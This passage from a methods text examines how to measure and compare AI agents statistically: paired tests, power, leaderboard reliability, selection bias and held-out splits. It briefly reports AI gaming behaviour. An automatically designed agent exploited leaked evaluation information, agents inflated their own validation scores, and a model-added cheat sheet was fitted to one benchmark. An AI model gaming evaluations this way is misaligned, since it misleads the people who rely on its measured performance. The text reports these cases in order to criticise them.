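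Suppose two systems both have DeepSWE-preview's variances, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. Var(d) is then 2 × 0.1132 × (1 − 0.8), or about 0.045. With one run each on 500 tasks, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 3.0 points to 2.3. With unlimited runs, pairing lowers it from 2.1 points to 0.95. Pairing and reruns therefore work best together, since pairing removes most of the variance from the choice of tasks and reruns reduce the variance between runs on the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that combining them can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

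### A test on 391 tasks

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 in several harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, as part of a larger study of how much the harness matters. The results below are for two of the harnesses, on the 391 tasks that every harness completed.

| | mini-SWE-agent passes | mini-SWE-agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code passes | 361 | 11 |
| Claude Code fails | 3 | 16 |

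Claude Code solved eight more tasks, a difference of 2.0 points. Both harnesses had the same outcome on 377 tasks, so the difference comes entirely from the other 14, which split 11 to 3. McNemar's exact test treats these 14 as fair coin tosses, because each would be equally likely to go either way if the harnesses were equally good. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 in either direction. Fourteen tosses have 16,384 possible outcomes, of which 940 are that uneven, so the p-value is 940/16,384 = 0.057, just above the customary threshold of 0.05.

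The standard error of the difference can be computed by scoring each task +1 if only Claude Code passes it, −1 if only mini-SWE-agent does, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 14/391 − (8/391)² = 0.0354, so the standard error is √(0.0354/391), or 0.95 percentage points. An analyst with only the two pass rates, 95.1% and 93.1%, would have to combine their separate standard errors, which gives 1.7 percentage points. The paired standard error already includes the variation from both the choice of tasks and the chance outcomes of the trials, because both affect each task's score.

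An approximate 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 0.2 to 3.9 points, which excludes zero, but the exact test does not reject equality. The normal approximation is rough with only 14 disagreements, and the exact test is the more cautious choice. Neither result justifies a firm conclusion. When each system has several runs, Liu and Han average each task's outcomes over the runs and then compute the interval across tasks.

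### What counts as one observation

These formulas assume that the N observations are independent, and a common mistake is to count repeated runs of the same task as independent observations. For DeepSWE-preview, treating ten runs of 500 tasks as 5,000 independent trials gives a standard error of 0.7 points, but the correct figure for new tasks is 1.6. Miller proposes averaging the trials of each task first, then computing the standard error across the task averages.

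Tasks can also come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. If an agent does well on one task in a group, it will probably do well on the others, so the group contains less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, add a correction for this:

Var(clustered) = Var(unclustered) + (1/N²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

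Here sᵢ is the score on task i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different tasks from the same group. Miller computed both versions of the standard error for real models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so MGSM's 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 unrelated ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

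Miller's threefold increase came from questions that share a passage, not from repeated sampling of the same item, as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such calculations, states. Treating the whole group as the unit solves both problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by testing models on several paraphrases of each question and resampling whole questions. It cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

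Coding benchmarks have groups too, since SWE-bench Verified takes many issues from the same projects. Clustering by project is appropriate for a claim about projects outside the benchmark. With only a few projects, however, the clustered formula is unreliable and tends to underestimate standard errors.

A comparison can also count too few observations. In *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026) compared 22 agent frameworks on three benchmarks: BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC (school science). Their table lists each framework's mean accuracy and "SEM", the usual abbreviation for standard error of the mean. They computed the SEM from only the three benchmark scores.

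| Framework | BBH, % | GSM8K, % | ARC, % | Mean, % | "SEM" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Agents-Python | 91.06 | 44.31 | 92.45 | 75.94 | 15.82 |
| Pydantic-AI | 90.71 | 44.44 | 92.67 | 75.94 | 15.76 |
| Agency-Swarm | 34.57 | 37.58 | 27.51 | 33.22 | 2.98 |

The 15.8 in 75.9 ± 15.8 is large mostly because this framework, like most of the others, did much worse on GSM8K than on the other two benchmarks. It doesn't measure how the mean would change with new questions or a rerun, so a reader who takes it as an error bar will wrongly conclude that the study can barely measure these frameworks. Even if GSM8K contributed only 1,000 of the study's 16,495 tasks, the sampling error on a score of 44% would be about 1.6 points, and would contribute a third of that to the error in the three-benchmark mean.

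Pairing scores by benchmark removes the effect of differences in benchmark difficulty. The first two frameworks differ by +0.35, −0.13 and −0.22 points on the three benchmarks. With benchmarks as the unit, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.18 points, although three benchmarks are too few to support claims about a fourth. Rasheed and colleagues explain that their SEM describes how much a framework's scores vary across benchmarks. The standard deviation, 27.4 points for OpenAI-Agents-Python, would describe that better, because a standard error shrinks as benchmarks are added even if the scores vary just as much.

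Rasheed and colleagues' analysis of variance has a similar problem. It tests whether average accuracy differs between the three benchmarks within each type of framework. For frameworks built from agents with separate roles, the result was highly significant because GSM8K was harder than the other benchmarks, but they take it as evidence that those frameworks vary considerably.

### How small a difference a study can detect

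The power of a test is the chance that it detects a true difference of a given size. By convention, researchers plan for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs each system needs as

runs = 2 · [ (1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ ]²

where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With σ at 1.5 points, halving the gain to detect from 2 points to 1 raises the number from 9 runs per system to 36. The answer depends strongly on σ. For a 1-point gain it falls to 8 runs at the lowest standard deviation they observed, 0.7 points, and rises to 51 at the highest, 1.8 points.

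The formula assumes that run scores follow a normal distribution, which fitted 11 of the 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature tested. It also assumes that σ is known. By this formula, two runs per system are enough to detect a 5-point gain, but two runs give almost no information about σ, so the evaluator needs an estimate from earlier reruns.

These runs all use the same tasks, which is the larger limitation. The next table gives the smallest gap a study would detect with 80% power for the invented pair of systems above, with a correlation of 0.8 on 500 tasks.

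| Runs per system | Smallest gap on the same 500 tasks, points | Smallest gap for new tasks of the same kind, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.7 |

A team that has run each version 36 times can be confident of a 1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified and still not know whether the new version is better at fixing other issues. The first column is enough for many purposes, such as checking whether an edit had any effect.

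Miller's formula for the number of tasks covers both kinds of luck:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ Var(d) + ( E[a(1 − a)] + E[b(1 − b)] ) / m ] / Δ²

In one of Miller's examples, where Var(d) is 1/9 and scores don't vary between runs, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. He suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. In another example, with 198 questions and scores that vary a lot between runs, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would only reduce it to 6.6.

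When each system has run once, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference of Δ in success rate is roughly 7.85·f/Δ², where f is the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree. In Liu and Han's first set of runs, two harnesses with the same model disagreed on about 14% of tasks. At that rate, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 440 tasks, a 2-point difference about 2,700, and a 1-point difference about 11,000.

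For small task sets, the approximation is too optimistic. McNemar's test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.0625. On 45 tasks, two runs disagree on about six, so there are often too few disagreements for a significant result, whatever the true difference. Liu and Han calculate that a single run of each system on 45 tasks detects a 13-point gap about half the time, and that no gap reaches 80% power at this rate of disagreement. On their larger set of 445 scored tasks, a single run of each system detects a gap of about 5 points 80% of the time. For a model whose runs disagreed on fewer tasks, the gap detectable at that rate was 3.7 points.

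A company that tests its own agent after every change also needs many runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 trials of each test scenario. With 50 scenarios and complex agent runs at $5 to $15 each, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. A standard one-sided calculation also gives 100 trials if the old version's success rate is known to be 90% and the evaluator accepts a 10% risk of missing the drop. If the old version's rate also has to be measured, each version needs about 215 trials.

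Bhardwaj's software therefore returns one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive, which means there have been too few trials to decide. To save trials, it can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after each trial. The test divides the probability of the results so far if the agent has got worse by their probability if it has not. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, it stops and reports a drop when this ratio exceeds 18, or no drop when the ratio falls below about 0.11. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the test reduced the number of trials by 78%. Checking an ordinary p-value after each trial and stopping once it falls below 0.05 is not a substitute, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

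### When no significant difference means equality

A non-significant result may mean that two systems are equally good or that the study was too small to tell them apart. On 45 tasks, a test usually finds no significant difference even between systems several points apart. To support a claim of equality, the evaluator has to choose a margin (the largest difference that would not matter in practice) and show that the true difference lies within it.

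The usual method is to compute a 90% interval for the difference and check whether it lies entirely inside the margin. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for whether system A could be better by more than the margin and one for whether it could be worse by more than that. Liu and Han's results for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 391 tasks, with a third harness, OpenCode, show why the method matters.

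| Pair of harnesses | Tasks passed by only the first / only the second | Difference, points | 90% interval, points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent | 11 / 3 | +2.0 | +0.4 to +3.9 | 0.057 |
| Claude Code, OpenCode | 10 / 3 | +1.8 | +0.2 to +3.5 | 0.092 |
| mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode | 4 / 5 | −0.3 | −1.7 to +1.2 | 1.00 |

None of the three differences is significant at the 5% level, but the data show only the last pair to be equal to within 2 points. For the other two, the data rule out a gap of more than 5 points, but Claude Code could still lead by 3 points, a difference many developers would care about.

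Showing that two systems are equal within a small margin takes more data than most agent studies have. Suppose two systems are truly equal and disagree on 14% of tasks. A study then needs about 480 tasks, with one run each, for an 80% chance of getting an interval inside ±5 points, and about 3,000 tasks for ±2 points.

Evaluators should set the margin before they see the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does, because otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to produce the answer they want. Liu and Han tightened their margin from 10 points to 5 after running their larger task set, then reported the narrowest of 2, 3 and 5 points that contained each interval. This did not raise the error rate, since such a statement is false only if the interval misses the true difference on one particular side, which happens at most 5% of the time.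 Setting the margin after seeing the results does affect the interpretation, because whether a 5-point difference is negligible depends on how people will use the agent, not on how many tasks are available.

### Several comparisons at once

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%, and with twenty it is 64%. Holm's method keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, even when the tests share data. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, the analyst raises it to match.

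In the table above, multiplying the p-value of 0.057 by 3 gives 0.17, multiplying 0.092 by 2 gives 0.18, and the last p-value stays at 1. The evidence for a difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent looked borderline on its own, but it is weak as one of three comparisons.

The correction covers only the comparisons that the analyst includes. Liu and Han ran another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, twice in each harness on 445 tasks. In the first run, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart. In the second, OpenCode led by 3.4 points with a p-value of 0.008, or 0.024 after Holm's correction for the three pairs of harnesses. Averaged over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and the corrected p-value was 0.16. A team that had made only the second run would have reported a significant lead even after this correction. The lead would not have been significant if the correction had covered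 all twelve differences between harnesses that the study reports for this task set. Choosing the best of many variants and reporting its score on the tasks used to choose it adds another bias that adjusting p-values does not remove.

With many systems, analysts can first test whether any of them differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which treats each question as a unit that every model has answered. For two models, it gives the same result as the paired t-test built on Miller's standard error. The paper also extends the method to grouped questions, using a statistical model that assumes the same correlation within every group. Miller's clustered formula doesn't need this assumption, so a disagreement between the two methods suggests that some groups are much more uniform than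 others.

### Why more tasks may not settle a ranking

A leaderboard ranks many systems, and readers often take it as a ranking of the underlying models. Its reliability for that purpose depends on the harnesses as well as on the tasks. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests whose scores depend on such conditions, splits the variance of scores into components and calculates how much each one disturbs a ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with almost 30,000 trials of 54 models in 13 harnesses. They define the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark as

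reliability = V_M / [ V_M + V_MT / n_T + V_MH / n_H + V_R / (n_T·n_H) ]

V_M is the variance of lasting differences between models. V_MT is the model-by-task interaction, V_MH is the model-by-harness interaction, and V_R is the remaining variation, including random variation between runs. The benchmark has n_T tasks and uses n_H harnesses. Reliability is 1 when the scores reflect only lasting differences between models and 0 when they reflect none. The formula omits harness effects that are equal for every model because they don't change the ranking.

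Adding tasks reduces V_MT/n_T and V_R/(n_T·n_H) but not V_MH/n_H. As the number of tasks grows, reliability approaches V_M / (V_M + V_MH/n_H). If V_M and V_MH are equal, for example, reliability cannot exceed 0.67 with two harnesses or 0.75 with three, however many tasks the benchmark contains.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that the reliability of the model rankings ranges from 0.15 to 0.84 across the nine benchmarks. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise it by at most about 0.10 on any benchmark, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks. Rankings of complete agent systems had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, because the model-by-harness interaction is then part of what the leaderboard is meant to measure. For system rankings, the formula divides all the error by the number of tasks, so more tasks always help.

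Even with reliability that high, a leaderboard may not be able to separate two systems with similar scores. Reliability compares the error with the spread of scores across all systems, so a leaderboard that includes very weak and very strong systems can have a reliability of 0.95 while the order of neighbouring systems is close to random. In a pooled analysis of all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that many neighbouring models had roughly even odds of being in the right order. A buyer choosing between two systems therefore still needs a paired test of those two.

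The estimates for models are also uncertain, because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, which is very little data for estimating V_MH. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two harnesses' model rankings was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The leaderboard also had few repeated trials, so the analysis cannot separate luck in the runs from how well a particular combination of model and harness suits a particular task. The general point does not depend on these estimates, since it follows from the formula whenever V_MH is above zero. Liu and Han also cite a generalizability study by Srinivasan (2026) as evidence that interactions matter. In that study, the choice of agent alone explained under 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the agent-by-task interaction explained 7 to 23%.

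To rank general ability, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks. They project that reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Their estimates of model ability had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with rankings on four benchmarks outside the analysis, compared with 0.46 for a simple mean of the nine scores. Three of those four comparisons included only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

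## Choosing on one set of tasks and testing on another

People who build agents usually try many versions and keep the one with the highest score. Part of that score is luck, because a version that had a lucky run is more likely to be kept. The remedy is to choose the version on one set of tasks and measure it on another.

### What developers tune

Harness designers rarely change the model's weights, but they can fit almost everything else to a benchmark. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had language models improve other agents' harnesses and tracked eight things the models could edit: the prompt, context management, the step limit, retry and timeout rules, tool descriptions, answer extraction, retrieval rules and reasoning effort. In one run on OfficeQA, a set of questions about enterprise documents, Claude Opus 5 added a cheat sheet about the documents' tables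 and tried three to six parallel attempts per question. The cheat sheet is useful only for that collection of documents, and the extra attempts use more computation.

Memory can also fit a benchmark too closely. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write lessons from finished tasks into permanent memory. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Errors accumulated, especially when the agents kept a lesson just because it improved the task it came from. Tang and colleagues instead try each lesson temporarily on three groups of tasks: ones where it should help, look-alikes where it should not apply, and ones the agent already solves. For their statistical guarantee to hold, they must use one set of tasks for any rewording of a lesson and fresh tasks for the final decision on whether to keep it.

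Many studies set aside some development tasks as validation tasks, used only to choose between candidates. HarnessOpt-Bench enforces this separation in software. The model that edits the harness has access to full records of the agent's work on the development tasks, but only to an average score for the validation tasks. It receives nothing from the held-out tasks, which the server runs after the model submits its final harness.

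Papers label their task sets differently, so a reader has to check how the researchers used each set. *HierFlow* (2026) lists 86 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, as training data, while *RoleFlow* (2026) uses the label "validation" for a set of the same size. *VeRO* (2026) uses GAIA's validation set as its held-out set, because GAIA's makers keep the official test answers private.

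### The bias from picking the best

Suppose ten variants are equally good and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant's score exceeds its true pass rate by about 7.7 points on average. With two variants the average excess is 2.8 points, and with a hundred it is 12.5. An error of 5 points is realistic, since DeepSWE-preview would have about that standard error in a single run on 89 tasks, the size of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench.

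In practice the errors are not independent, because developers test all the variants on the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy, every variant scores too high. The error of each variant then has a shared part and a part of its own. The shared part moves all the scores equally, so it cannot affect which variant wins, and it averages to zero. The bias comes only from the variants' own parts:

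average excess = σ · √(1 − ρ) · eₙ

Here σ is the standard error of one score, ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors, and eₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (1.54 for n = 10). For example, ten variants might have DeepSWE-preview's variances and success probabilities with a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. If each variant runs once on each of 89 tasks, ρ is about 0.4 and the excess is 6.0 points. Unlimited reruns on the same tasks would reduce the excess to about 2.5 points, which come from tasks that happen to suit the winner.

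A team that compares the best of its ten variants with a single version of a rival's system would therefore lead by 6 points on average even if all eleven systems were equally good. The shared luck cancels in that comparison, but it still affects the published score and any comparison with a system tested on other tasks.

Picking the highest-scoring variant is still worthwhile when the variants' true pass rates differ. If the true pass rates of ten variants have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the independent errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, then on average the winner's score is 8.3 points above the mean of the ten and its true pass rate is 1.1 points above that mean.

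Measuring the winner on fresh tasks removes the bias, since luck on the old tasks doesn't affect the new score. That score is as likely to be too high as too low, but it can still be far off. A single run of DeepSWE-preview on 34 held-out tasks would have a standard error of about 8 points, so a held-out set needs to be as large as the calculations in the previous section require. A held-out set also works only once, because if the developers see the result, change the system and measure again, the held-out tasks have become development tasks.

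### How different the held-out tasks should be

Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general the claim, the more the held-out set should differ from what the developers worked on. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality. In their scheme, a "task" is a kind of work, such as booking a flight, and individual problems are samples of it.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
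|---|---|---|
| One kind of work under fixed conditions | New problems of the same sort | 1 of 1 |
| One kind of work as conditions change | Problems from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any work in one domain, such as web browsing | New kinds of work | 1 of 8 |
| Work in any domain | New domains | 0 of 2 |

This 2024 count was generous because it included benchmarks whose makers had only said they would add a holdout. Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no holdout and no announced plan to add one.

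Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the harm with STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the tasks in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, STeP adds "/user/" and the name to the web address, a method that fails if the site changes its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this is a sensible design for tasks known in advance, but the score would mislead a buyer who wants an agent for other websites. Holding out a random half of the tasks would not have exposed the problem, because both halves would contain the same six websites.

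A random split of SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness, since it puts issues from Django on both sides. A prompt that explains how to run Django's tests will raise the score on the held-out half too. The held-out score is fair evidence for a claim about future Django issues, but a claim about unfamiliar projects requires keeping all of a project's issues on the same side. *VERSE* (2026), a method that automatically improves coding harnesses, splits by date and by language. It draws its 110 training and 50 validation tasks from releases up to February 2026 and tests on 108 tasks from March, all from Python projects. A second test uses 107 tasks from July, 20 in Python and the rest in Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript.

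Comparing the gains from tuning on similar and dissimilar tasks shows how much of an improvement is general. *AgentPSO* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with four copies of a model, each with its own written reasoning instructions, and repeatedly rewrites the instructions based on what worked. The copies answer separately and vote. On 200 held-out problems from the mathematics set DeepMath, the original instructions scored 72.5%, instructions tuned on other DeepMath problems scored 79.5%, and instructions tuned on general reasoning puzzles scored 75.0%. Tuning on puzzles therefore produced about a third of the improvement that tuning on DeepMath did, although its 2.5-point gain is only five problems.

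At the widest level, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) holds out whole benchmarks covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, weather forecasting and machine-learning research.

Models can also be held out to test a claim that a harness suits any model. Ursekar and colleagues ran every finished harness with two models that the search had not used. On three of their four benchmarks, every harness kept only part of its gain with these models.

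### When the split changes the ranking

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. An agent trains a model for each one and earns a medal if its entry would have placed high enough among the human entries. Because the full set is expensive to run, there is also a recommended Lite set of 22 competitions. *MARS* (2026) gives leaderboard results for the Lite set, and *Pro² Agent* (2026) for all 75. The middle column below is calculated from the other two, assuming both papers report the same runs.

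| Agent | Lite set (22), % | Other 53, % | All 75, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent, medals | 68.2 | 21 | 35.1 |
| InternAgent, medals | 62.1 | 26 | 36.4 |
| R&D-Agent, valid entries | 77.3 | 43 | 53.3 |
| InternAgent, valid entries | 100.0 | 95 | 96.4 |

R&D-Agent leads by 6 points on the Lite set and trails by 1 point on the full set. Neither lead is secure, because the Lite scores have standard errors of about 3 points each over three runs and the gap on the full set amounts to one competition. The valid entries are more informative, since R&D-Agent failed to produce one more than half the time outside the Lite set, a weakness that the Lite set mostly hides. The two agents also used different models and graphics processors, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the harness.

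*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) controlled those factors by giving six research agents the same model, the same code editor and 100 experiments on each of 18 machine-learning problems. Autoresearch, which keeps an edit only if it improves the validation score, improved results by an average of 0.192 of the metric's full range. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a tree of alternatives, improved them by 0.193. The researchers then divided the problems by how often small edits helped. Autoresearch ranked first where they often helped and sixth where they rarely did, so a subset drawn mainly from one group would have put it at the top or near the bottom.

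They made this division after seeing the results, and both groups are small. They also used the finding to design a new agent, AdaptiveSearch, which begins like Autoresearch and explores more widely once progress stalls. It had the best score, 0.208, but they tested it on the same 18 problems that the finding came from, so its lead still needs to be confirmed on new problems.

### Automated search for better harnesses

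A program can try far more variants than a person can, so selection bias matters most when the search is automatic. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024), a language model writes new agents as code, tests them and adds them to an archive that guides the next attempts. *AFlow* (2024) searches over workflows, also written as code, using a tree search that expands promising candidates.

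Both held out test tasks. For its experiment on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, ADAS used 20 validation and 60 test questions, all from the easy public set with grids of at most 5 by 5 cells. Each validation question therefore counted for 5 percentage points. Running every agent five times reduced the effect of chance differences between runs, but a design could still win because it suited a few of the 20 questions. The paper also shows test scores for every agent the search discovered, and a reader who picks the agent with the highest score is selecting on the test set.

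AFlow reported an average of 80.3% over six datasets, 5.7% better than hand-designed methods and 19.5% better than earlier automated ones. Its successor, *A²Flow* (2025), uses one validation task for every four test tasks, and HierFlow calls this ratio common practice. More recent studies, including *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), have split Terminal-Bench in at least three ways.

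| Study | Benchmark | Development tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | ARC, small grids | 20 | 60 |
| HierFlow | HumanEval | 33 | 131 |
| HierFlow | MBPP | 86 | 341 |
| Ursekar and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 17 + 36 for validation | 36 |
| HarnessMinusMinus | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 18 + 18 for validation | 53 |
| Wang and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45 + 10 for validation | 34 |

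Scores from the last three rows are not comparable with one another, even for the same system, because the held-out tasks differ.

These searches have mostly done poorly in retests. When Hwang and colleagues ran ADAS on DeepMath, the agent it selected scored 62.3% on held-out problems, while a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 68.8%. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared ADAS, AFlow and four similar systems with a majority vote over five samples, including the cost of search and validation. The vote usually matched or beat them, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, on which the automated systems helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

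*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) reran the winners of its searches. In the SmartWay setting, the ADAS winner's success rate fell from 36.0% to 33.7% and the AFlow winner's from 43.0% to 38.7%. Both falls are within the error of the reruns, but falls would also be expected from selection bias. The AFlow winner had also exploited leaked information about the evaluation. In the MapGPT setting, both winners stayed above the baseline on rerun.

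Wang and colleagues tested a newer method that lets an agent rewrite the whole harness. When they searched and measured on the same 89 tasks, the average pass@1 of three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. They then searched on 45 of the tasks, chose a harness using another 10, and measured it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% before and after the search. They conclude that the search overfits severely.

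Their experiment is too small to support that conclusion. The gain on the original tasks was only 2.1 points, and 34 tasks are too few to tell reliably whether a gain of that size has disappeared. If two runs disagree on 14% of tasks, the standard error of their difference on 34 tasks is about 6 points. Averaging over two runs and three models reduces this error, but not enough. With only 10 validation tasks, each worth 10 points, the search might also have found a better harness and failed to select it. The result does show that there was no large general improvement.

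In HarnessOpt-Bench, held-out gains depended on how good the harness was at the start, which may explain why some searches succeed and others fail. On Terminal-Bench, a simple harness that scored 24% gained about 10 points on average, while one that scored 38% gained about 1 point. On GAIA, a harness that scored 60% also gained about 1 point. Automated search can therefore improve a weak harness, but these results give little evidence that it does the same for a good one.

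*Meta-Harness* (2026) reports better results from a good starting position. With Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, its automatically found harness beat the hand-engineered Terminus-KIRA. Wang and colleagues object that such studies use feedback from the same benchmark on which they report final scores. The objection does not apply to the other experiments in *Meta-Harness*, where harnesses also worked on new text-classification datasets and, in mathematics, with new models.

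Wang and colleagues also found clear gains in long games, where the agent may revise its harness while it plays. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise its harness and 43.3 when the harness was fixed, with the same number of actions in both cases. The researchers designed this test to measure adaptation to each game, so the result shows that revising the harness was a good use of actions, but not whether the revised harness would help in a new game.

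### Validation scores that are too high

In 115 of the 162 HarnessOpt-Bench runs with a validation score, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. We would expect about 81 such runs if the two sets of tasks were equally hard and selection had no effect. Ursekar and colleagues note that the test tasks may be harder, so they claim only that the best validation score is optimistic.

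Choosing by validation score is still useful. In 15 of 18 VERSE runs, the harness with the best validation score did at least as well on similar held-out tasks as the last harness of the search. It was up to 6.8 points better and never more than 1.6 points worse. *MemoHarness* (2026) also chooses by validation score, even though its final harness scores lower on Terminal-Bench than the 83.3% reached midway through the search.

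Machine-learning agents face the same problem within each task. On MLE-bench, an agent trains many models, scores them on validation data and submits one, which the benchmark grades on hidden test data. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) in which choosing the submission by its test score instead raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Real agents cannot see the test scores, and choosing by them also favors models that scored well by luck, so this gain is an upper limit on what better selection could recover.

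AIRA_2 attributes the gap to two causes. Agents compute their own validation scores, which a bug or a trick can inflate. They also use the same validation data to guide the search and to make the final choice, so the bias grows as the search gets longer. Better grading code addresses the first cause, and reserving separate data for the final choice addresses the second.

FML-bench removes one source of error by running all evaluations itself and showing agents only validation results, but validation and test improvements still differ. The average absolute difference ranged from 0.025 for The AI Scientist v2 to 0.045 for OpenEvolve, compared with average test improvements of 0.13 to 0.19. Because these differences are absolute, they include noise in both directions as well as bias.

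### Tuning effort as a budget

A held-out set gives an unbiased score for each system, but the comparison can still be unfair if the developers spent weeks tuning their own system and only an afternoon tuning the rival's. The computation used for tuning is easy to leave out of the comparison because it happens before the test.

Hwang and colleagues count the model calls used for validation and tuning as well as those used in the final test. On DeepMath, AgentPSO used 2,200 calls in all. The initial validation took 80, for four agents on 20 problems each. Ten rounds of tuning took 1,320, with each agent using 33 per round (10 for training problems, 3 to rewrite the instructions and 20 for validation problems). The final test took 800, for four agents on 200 problems each. They then enlarged the budgets of several rivals to match. They raised the majority vote from 4 samples per problem to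 11, extended a debate between four agents from two rounds to three, and gave the prompt optimiser GEPA more calls for tuning.

| Method | Total calls | Accuracy on DeepMath, % |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPSO | 2,200 | 79.5 |
| GEPA | about 2,240 | 77.5 |
| Majority vote | 2,200 | 72.5 |
| Debate | 2,400 | 69.5 |
| ADAS | about 4,700 | 61.0 |

The extra calls did not help GEPA or the debate, whose scores in the main experiment were 77.8% and 70.0%. This suggests that the number of calls alone does not explain AgentPSO's result. But AgentPSO leads GEPA by only four problems out of 200, which is too few to rank the two.

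Whether these budgets are equal depends on the size of the test set, because tuning happens once while voting is repeated for every new problem. For N problems, AgentPSO needs 1,400 + 4N calls and the majority vote needs 11N, so the totals are equal at N = 200, the size of this test set. For 20 problems, AgentPSO would need almost seven times as many calls as the vote, and for 2,000 problems, less than half as many. GEPA produces a single prompt, so if it needs one call per problem, it would use about 4,000 calls for 2,000 problems, compared with AgentPSO's 9,400. A fair report gives the number of tuning calls and the number of calls per problem separately.

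The count also omits design work. Hwang and colleagues settled on four agents after trying two to five on DeepMath, and the 2,200 calls do not include those trials. Few papers record such work, and human effort is even harder to measure. A practical minimum is to give each system the same development tasks, the same feedback and the same number of evaluated variants. HarnessOpt-Bench does this for the models that optimise harnesses, but it does not limit the tokens they use to think about their edits.

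Published comparisons often fall short of this minimum. In its mathematics tests, *MetaAgent-X* (2026) represents ADAS with an agent that ADAS had found earlier on another mathematics benchmark, while its own system was trained with the models used in the comparison. No ready-made agent existed for code, so it ran a new ADAS search with those models and chose the result on validation tasks. The code comparison is fairer because ADAS could adapt to the same conditions.

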